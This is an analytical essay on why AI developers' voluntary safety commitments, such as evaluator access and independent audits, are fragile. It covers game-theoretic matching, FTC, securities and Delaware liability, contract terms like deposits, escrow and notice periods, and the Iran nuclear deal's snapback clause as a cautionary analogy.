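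Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

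The critics are right that the programme falls short of ordinary employee access, which would include reading the company's messages and speaking freely to colleagues. Whether OpenAI has withdrawn anything is less clear, since it calls this a first phase and Altman's promise set no deadline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, draws attention to the promise OpenAI chose to cite. The company's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the passage, in which OpenAI says it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The programme plausibly satisfies the accord, so OpenAI can report that it kept that promise while Altman's stronger one goes unfulfilled.

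### How matching works, and how it fails

A promise to match another company's conduct reduces the risk of going first. In a hypothetical case with two companies, suppose a company loses 4 points per round in staff time and exposed secrets when it gives evaluators full access. Its openness also increases public trust in the industry, which is worth 3 points to each company. A company that opens up alone has a net loss of 1 point. If the other company matches it, each has a net gain of 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 points.

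If one company then stops, it gets 3 for as long as the other continues, and the other loses 1. The second company will probably stop too, which leaves both with nothing. Assume it takes one round to react. Under Telser's rule, continuing is worth 2/(1 − *d*) and stopping is worth 3, so the arrangement holds if *d*, the weight on the next round, is at least one third, which is an easy condition to meet.

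Partial matching is harder to prevent. If the second company gives half the access, at half the cost and for half the benefit, it gets 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5, which is better than matching in full. The first company still gets 3 + 1.5 − 4 = 0.5. It would get nothing if both stopped, so its threat to end all access is not very credible. Its more natural response is to halve its own access too. The companies then still match each other, but at a lower level than either announced, and each gets 1.

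Anthropic's pledge did not formally depend on OpenAI's, so it would still stand if OpenAI stopped. But Anthropic could then give the same excuse it gave when it dropped its pledge to pause. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would have nothing left to match. OpenAI may not need an excuse, because its pilots with Apollo and Transluce last only months. It can let them expire, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had withdrawn or the projects had ended.

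METR's presence in both companies helps a little, because its researchers can compare the access each one gives them. At least at Anthropic, they are also free to describe the limits of that access. They would probably notice an unannounced reduction before any official did.

### A false statement or a change of plan

If a signatory hires an auditor in December, lets the contract lapse in the spring and tells nobody, the accord gives no one a legal claim against it. The company could still be liable under American law, chiefly for what it tells customers and investors about itself.

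A company that has ended its audits is making a false statement about the present if it still states on its website that an independent auditor checks its models. If it announces that it has ended them and explains why, it has changed its plan. A promise about the future is generally not deceptive merely because the company later breaks it. An accuser usually has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for making it. If the company says nothing about ending the audits, the case is harder, because much depends on whether people would still understand the old promise as describing what it does now.

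Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, the agency has to show a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anybody lost money.

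A 2004 case resembles a quiet withdrawal. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. According to the FTC, it did so anyway and only later rewrote its privacy policy to allow it. The FTC alleged that the original promise had become deceptive, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to data collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had made from the rentals.

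The sum was trivial, but an order can have larger consequences later. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken privacy promises to its users by accepting an order that required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC could similarly order a developer to undergo an audit it had abandoned. But compulsory audits can miss problems. The assessment for 2015 to 2017 judged Facebook's privacy controls effective, although in that period the company learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

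The FTC's best evidence of materiality against an AI developer might be the accord. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which makes it awkward to argue later that customers did not care about them. The developer could also argue that the accord was a political declaration rather than advertising, that the December dates appeared in somebody else's press statement, that "robust" is too vague to be false, and that it had only aimed to hold a board meeting. Most of these arguments would weaken once the company repeated the promise in its sales material.

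The FTC's remedies are limited in a first case. Since the Supreme Court's *AMG Capital* decision in 2021, the agency can no longer use its main route into federal court to recover consumers' money. Only the FTC can enforce the Act, so neither a customer nor another signatory can sue under it. Londono notes that the agency could punish broken promises under the accord, but it may not want to. Trump appoints its commissioners, and Duball observes that he left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

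Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry had been under way for weeks, according to Axios, so it cannot have begun as a response to a breach of the accord. The agency has not announced any charges, and it is not publicly known whether the inquiry concerns voluntary promises.

### What investors can claim

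Investors have more money at stake than most customers and can sue for themselves. Under Rule 10b-5, the general federal ban on securities fraud, they must prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a material false or misleading statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a case without proving reliance or loss.

In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A company that said nothing about audits would therefore be safer than one that described its auditor's work at length but left out that the work had stopped.

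Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over aspirational language. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned after violating the ethics code he had publicly promoted. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that such a code expresses aspirations and does not promise that everyone will follow it. Courts would probably treat "will aim to" the same way. Specific statements about safety carry more legal risk. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements about its safety record. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

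A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces a stricter rule. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a material false statement in the registration document without proving that the company knew it was false. The statutory protection for forecasts, which shelters listed companies that attach proper warnings, doesn't cover initial public offerings. This matters for Anthropic, whose prospectus warned in September of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports, citing Reuters. But liability under section 11 depends on whether the document was accurate when it took effect. If Anthropic described METR's access correctly, ending that access a year later would not make the prospectus false.

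Investors must also show that the lie cost them money. The share price may not move until an accident reveals that the audit contract had lapsed, so this remedy would mostly come after the harm the audit was supposed to prevent.

### Directors who stop looking

Shareholders can also sue the directors on the company's behalf. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, directors are liable for poor oversight if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a central risk, or set one up and consciously ignored its warnings. The test is hard to meet, and most claims fail. But in *Marchand* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

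The accord's fourth layer makes the first kind of claim harder, because a board with a safety committee has clearly set up a system. It makes the second kind easier, because the committee also receives the auditor's reports. If the committee reads that the controls are failing and does nothing, the minutes will be the plaintiffs' best evidence. A board that wanted to avoid creating such evidence would have a reason to let the audits lapse, but a court might call that bad faith if the board did it deliberately to avoid hearing bad news.

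An open and informed decision to leave the accord would be much safer. Courts rarely second-guess directors who considered the matter honestly, and breaking a voluntary pledge is not in itself illegal. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh the company's public purpose, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. Any damages for poor oversight go to the company, not to the government that obtained the promise.

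## Agreement terms that make withdrawal costly

The White House accord sets no consequences for leaving. Parties that want a firmer arrangement can agree beforehand to deliver in stages, put money at risk, require notice of withdrawal, keep some duties in force afterwards, leave assets with a third party, appoint an arbitrator, or have penalties return automatically. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which gave inspectors access in return for sanctions relief, combined several of these terms, but the United States, its most powerful member, left after three years.

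### Deposits and agreed damages

In the earlier numerical example, with *d* (the weight on the next round) at 0.5, a party gets 25 from withdrawing and 20 from continuing, so it does better to continue if withdrawing would forfeit a deposit of more than 5.

A bank or another neutral party should hold the money. The agreement also needs a trigger that both sides can check. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind uses the word "priority" to describe access, which would be too vague. A rule that AISI gets each model 21 days before any customer would leave much less to argue about.

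Setting the size of the deposit is difficult. If waiting three weeks for a test would cost a developer $200 million in sales, the developer would lose less by skipping the test and forfeiting a $10 million deposit. A sum that deters the largest developer may be more than a small developer can raise, so a share of revenue would work better than a flat amount.

Agreed damages, a sum the contract sets in advance, have much the same effect without tying up money. They are especially useful to a testing body, which would struggle to prove a financial loss if a developer skipped testing. Courts do not always enforce such clauses, however. In *Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a sum is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in performance. American courts ask, roughly, whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the loss.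 The English test suits access commitments better, since a government plausibly has a legitimate interest in testing a dangerous model even though the test has no market price.

Governments make awkward depositors, since an American agency would need funds from Congress for the deposit before it could sign.

### Delivery in parts

Suppose instead that the two sides divide each round into five equal parts, and that neither delivers its next part until the other has caught up. Withdrawing then gains only 5, a fifth of 25. At the last part of a round, continuing brings 12, made up of 2 from that part (a fifth of the round's 10) and 10 from later rounds (0.5 × 20). Continuing is worth even more earlier in the round, because more parts remain. Even two parts would be enough, since withdrawing at the last part would gain 12.5, while continuing would bring 5 + 10 = 15. With five parts, cooperation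 lasts as long as *d* is at least about 0.23, compared with 0.6 for undivided delivery.

This fails in a single deal with a known end, because there are no later rounds. At the last part, the party that delivers second gains 5 by withdrawing and only 2 by performing, so it will hold back. The other side can foresee this and will not deliver its own last part. The fourth part then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier part, so neither side delivers anything.

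Smaller parts do not remove the temptation, but they make it cheap to cure with a deposit.

| Arrangement at *d* = 0.5 | Withdrawing at the last part | Continuing | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rounds, one delivery each | 25 | 20 | Above 5 |
| Repeated rounds, five parts each | 5 | 12 | None |
| Single deal, one delivery | 25 | 10 | Above 15 |
| Single deal, five parts | 5 | 2 | Above 3 |
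| Single deal, fifty parts | 0.5 | 0.2 | Above 0.3 |

The parties can also avoid a known end date. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain runs for 36 months, and the two sides would do well to renew it while each still has something to lose by withdrawing.

The arithmetic depends on each part being worth a fifth of the whole. That is roughly true of chips, which the United States has licensed to the Emirates in instalments. It is less true of testing, because evaluators learn little from a fifth of a model. A developer could still deepen access in stages, first through its own servers and later with the safeguards removed. Some concessions, such as dropping a bill, cannot be staged because the government gives up the whole of it at once.

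### Notice, and duties that outlast the agreement

A notice period removes the advantage of withdrawing by surprise. In the example, a party gets 25 only because the other has already delivered. If it must give notice and perform for one more round, it gets 10 and then nothing, which is worse than the 20 it would get by staying. But a party that is ready to leave may also ignore the notice clause, so the clause needs to be secured by a deposit or enforceable in court.

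The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that only one day of notice remained. A well-drafted clause would restart the notice period after any suspension.

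Some duties matter most after the relationship ends. A testing agreement can require the testers to return or delete the developer's data, keep what they learned confidential, and use the results only for the agreed purpose. It can also require the developer to keep fixing security flaws in models the government already uses. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, and a transition clause with fixed terms would have specified each side's duties during that period.

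Duties to delete files and limit who sees test results are hard to enforce. Testers will still remember which attack worked after deleting the files, and a developer may never learn that another agency has read the results. A log of everyone who received the results would help, as would a right to have an outside auditor inspect it. These clauses would no longer restrain a government once it invoked national security.

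### Escrow and arbitration

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral agent holds something valuable and releases it when an agreed event occurs. Business customers have long used escrow for software. The agent holds the source code, and the customer gets it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. A government could similarly ask a developer to deposit a model's weights, which the agent would release if the developer withdrew.

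A model released from escrow would be of limited use to the government, which would need enough chips to run it and staff who understood it. The model would also fall behind the developer's newer ones within months. A third government could also block the release. If a British agent held an American model, the Commerce Department could require an export licence for the transfer, as it did for Mythos 5 in June 2026. Escrow therefore works better for money, documentation and older models than for frontier models.

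An injured party may be reluctant to sue a government in that government's own courts, so an agreement can provide for arbitration instead. The parties choose a private tribunal, can keep hearings confidential, and can pick arbitrators who understand the technology. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign awards. But a state can lose and still not pay, because courts generally refuse to let creditors seize property that a state uses for public purposes. Spain lost more than twenty arbitrations over subsidies that it promised to solar and wind investors and later cut, and it has resisted paying most of the awards. A ruling that takes two years also comes too late for a test that should have happened before a launch, although many arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator who can act within weeks.

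### What Iran gave up first

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The text, in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015), calls these undertakings "voluntary measures". Sanctions relief was to begin when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps.

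On paper, that made the exchange simultaneous, but Iran had to do its part before the IAEA could confirm anything. Hammond (2016), then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that by 16 January 2016 Iran had shipped over 12 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and disabled the core of its Arak reactor. Iran could reverse some of this by enriching more uranium or by taking the centrifuges back out of storage, where the IAEA monitored them. It could not reuse the reactor core, because the deal required it to fill the openings with concrete.

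The American concession was much easier to take back. The EU agreed to "terminate" its main economic sanctions, whereas the United States agreed only to "cease the application" of its own. The laws behind the American sanctions remained in force, so a president could reimpose them without asking Congress. The deal said that the administration would refrain from doing so, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", but named no penalty if it did. Iran said that it would respond by ceasing to perform its commitments "in whole or in part".

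### The American withdrawal and the cameras

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, after 90 and 180 days. The delay gave foreign companies time to leave Iran but did not benefit Iran itself.

Iran kept to the agreement for about another year, according to the IAEA findings in The Iran Primer's *Timeline*. By August 2019 it had exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It reduced the IAEA's access later, in steps. In February 2021 it suspended short-notice inspections and stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras at its declared sites. It agreed to store the footage for three months and hand it over if the United States lifted its sanctions. Iran's atomic energy organisation said the footage would otherwise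 be "deleted forever".

The recordings were a hostage, held in something like escrow except that Iran kept them itself. The IAEA had to trust Iran to keep them intact and could not take them if Iran changed its mind. The two sides extended the deal by a month and then let it expire. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

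Iran could reverse its changes to centrifuges and inspection rules but could not restore the missing record, although its foreign minister had called all its steps "reversible". The IAEA warned in a June 2022 report that lost data would prevent it from fully reconstructing how many centrifuge parts Iran had made since February 2021. A testing institute faces a similar problem if a developer cuts off its access for a year and then restores it. The institute can examine the current model but may never learn what the company did with the models it was unable to examine.

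### The snapback clause, step by step

The deal's designers saw Iran as the party that might cheat, so they added a procedure, usually called snapback, that would restore UN sanctions without a new agreement among the great powers.

1. A participant that thinks another is not performing complains to a joint commission of all the participants, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers can take another 15 days. Alongside or instead of them, a three-member board can give an opinion that does not bind anyone.
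3. The commission considers that opinion for up to five days.
4. If the complaining participant is still dissatisfied and considers the failure significant, it can stop performing, notify the UN Security Council, or both.
5. Within 30 days of the notice, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
6. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return when the 30 days end.

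Sievers and Daws (2020) explain in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention* that the wording of the resolution in step 5 reverses the usual effect of a veto. Normally, Russia or China could veto sanctions on Iran. Here the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so any one permanent member can bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution.

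The United States tried first, in August 2020. In a paper that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it argued that the Council's resolution gave it a fixed right to start the process, and that it had not lost this right by leaving a "non-binding political arrangement". Ahram Online's *UN council president says no further action on US sanctions move* (2020) reports that 13 of the Council's 15 members disagreed because the United States had quit the deal, and that the Council's president declined to act. No court decided the point, but in practice the United States could not use the remedy after leaving.

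France, Germany and Britain took their complaint to the joint commission in January 2020, and the participants then extended its deadline indefinitely. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and the IAEA put its stockpile at nearly 50 times the permitted size. The three European governments offered to delay snapback if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about the stockpile and returned to serious talks. On 28 August, they gave formal notice that Iran was in "significant non-performance" (E3, 2025).

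South Korea, as Council president, submitted a resolution to continue the relief, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. It got four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use a veto, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A proposal to extend the deal failed by the same margin a week later, and the 30 days ended on 27 September.

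The timing is consistent with the incentives a fixed deadline creates. The right to trigger snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. When a threat is about to expire, its holders have a reason to carry it out, and the other side has less reason to concede if it can hold out until the deadline.

### Whom the clause protected

Snapback protected the governments that had lifted sanctions in case Iran stopped performing, but it gave Iran no protection against the American withdrawal. Iran could complain to the joint commission and, under the deal's wording, even notify the Security Council, but that notice could only restore sanctions on Iran. Iran's one effective remedy was to stop performing, which lost it the goodwill of the European governments that had stayed in the deal.

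European companies also risked penalties. Under the deal, any UN sanctions that returned would not apply to contracts signed beforehand, but this did not stop the United States from using its own laws to punish companies that kept trading with Iran.

An automatic clause also could not make other governments accept the result. Iran, Russia and China call the European notice void, partly because they say the three European governments had broken their own commitments. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), Iran, Russia and China treat the whole resolution as expired, while the Europeans say the old sanctions are back in force. Because Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, refuse to recognise the sanctions, they are weaker than the resolution provided for.

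Snapback did not restore access either. Iran's security council threatened to suspend cooperation with the IAEA if the sanctions returned (TRT World's *Iran says it will halt cooperation with IAEA*). The clause's effect is hard to isolate from that of war, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA has not inspected those sites since. In June 2026, during a second war, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum. The IAEA's head expected inspections to follow, but Iran would allow them only after a final deal (News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). On 15 November, a deputy foreign minister again made access conditional on Iran's terms and a permanent end to the war (Veja's *A condição do Irã para permitir inspeções nucleares da ONU no país*). The US withdrawal from the nuclear deal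 in 2018 gives Iran an obvious reason not to go first again.

### Automatic penalties for AI agreements

A legislature could build a similar mechanism when developers give access in exchange for lighter regulation. It would pass the strict law at once but suspend it for developers that give a testing body early access. If the testing body certified that a developer had stopped giving access, the suspension would end for that company after 30 days unless ministers chose to extend it. The government would not have to start a new bill after a withdrawal.

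That version repeats the Iran deal's fault of protecting only one side, in this case the government. In a fairer version, if the government missed a delivery of computing power or misused test results, the developer's duties would lapse automatically and an escrow agent would pay it an agreed sum. Someone independent should decide whether either side has a valid claim, since a testing body that certifies its own grievance has too much power. A later parliament could still repeal the provision that lifts the developer's duties, so the developer's protection would depend mainly on the money.

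### Safety tools that outlast their maker

An open licence protects users of a safety tool without any of these arrangements. AISI released Inspect, its software for evaluating AI models, in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change the code free of charge. If AISI abandoned Inspect, a developer or a foreign institute could keep running its copy and pay someone else to maintain it. AISI could put future versions under stricter terms, but it would struggle to cancel permission for copies people already have. The Apache 2.0 licence, a common alternative, explicitly grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence.

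Hosted tools don't offer this security. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text, runs on the company's servers, so customers lose it if OpenAI closes it or cuts them off. In October 2025 OpenAI also published gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache licence. Its two models classify content according to a policy the user writes. A government that has downloaded a copy can keep using it indefinitely, but has no right to the next version, and a classifier that nobody updates will miss new ways of evading it.

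Open tools also do not provide access to the models they test. Inspect gives a model tasks and scores its answers. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI still had Inspect but could not run it on that model.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some tools closed, because attackers can probe a published classifier until they find what it misses. Giving the government a private copy under a perpetual licence would meet that concern, and the government would then depend on the developer only for updates.

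### Proposals for agreements that others can verify

In September 2025 a group of scientists and former politicians issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister was still calling for an international agreement, which suggests that governments had not yet reached one.

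*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track chips. The institute concedes that the political will for this does not yet exist.

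Both proposals mainly concern agreements between states, but a bargain between one government and one developer could borrow from them. For example, a developer could give testers a cryptographic fingerprint of the model they examined. An inspector could later use it to confirm that the model on the company's servers is the same one, without taking a copy.

The most common objection to checks is that any thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose trade secrets or military weaknesses. The Iranian official who refused access in November said that the IAEA's request was "probably" meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. That may be an excuse, but information about the damage would be useful to whoever bombed the site. Monitoring devices that report only whether a rule was kept would reduce the problem, if both sides trusted the devices' makers.

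A more serious objection, specific to escrow, is theft. Every additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and an agent that held several companies' models would attract the most capable thieves. Anthropic now treats protection against theft by states as a joint task for the whole industry, so an escrow agent could hardly promise it alone. The agent could make theft harder by splitting the decryption key among several holders, but any holder whose share is essential could then block a legitimate release.

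The hardest objection to answer with better drafting is that governments refuse to bind their security powers. The executive order of June 2026 preserved every existing power, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls on Anthropic's models. No administration is likely to sign a clause that stops it from acting on a danger it has discovered. It might accept terms that leave the power intact but attach obligations to its use, such as giving written reasons, giving notice when there is no emergency, or paying a developer that has kept its side of the agreement. The developer could then also stop performing without penalty, the only remedy Iran had in 2018.
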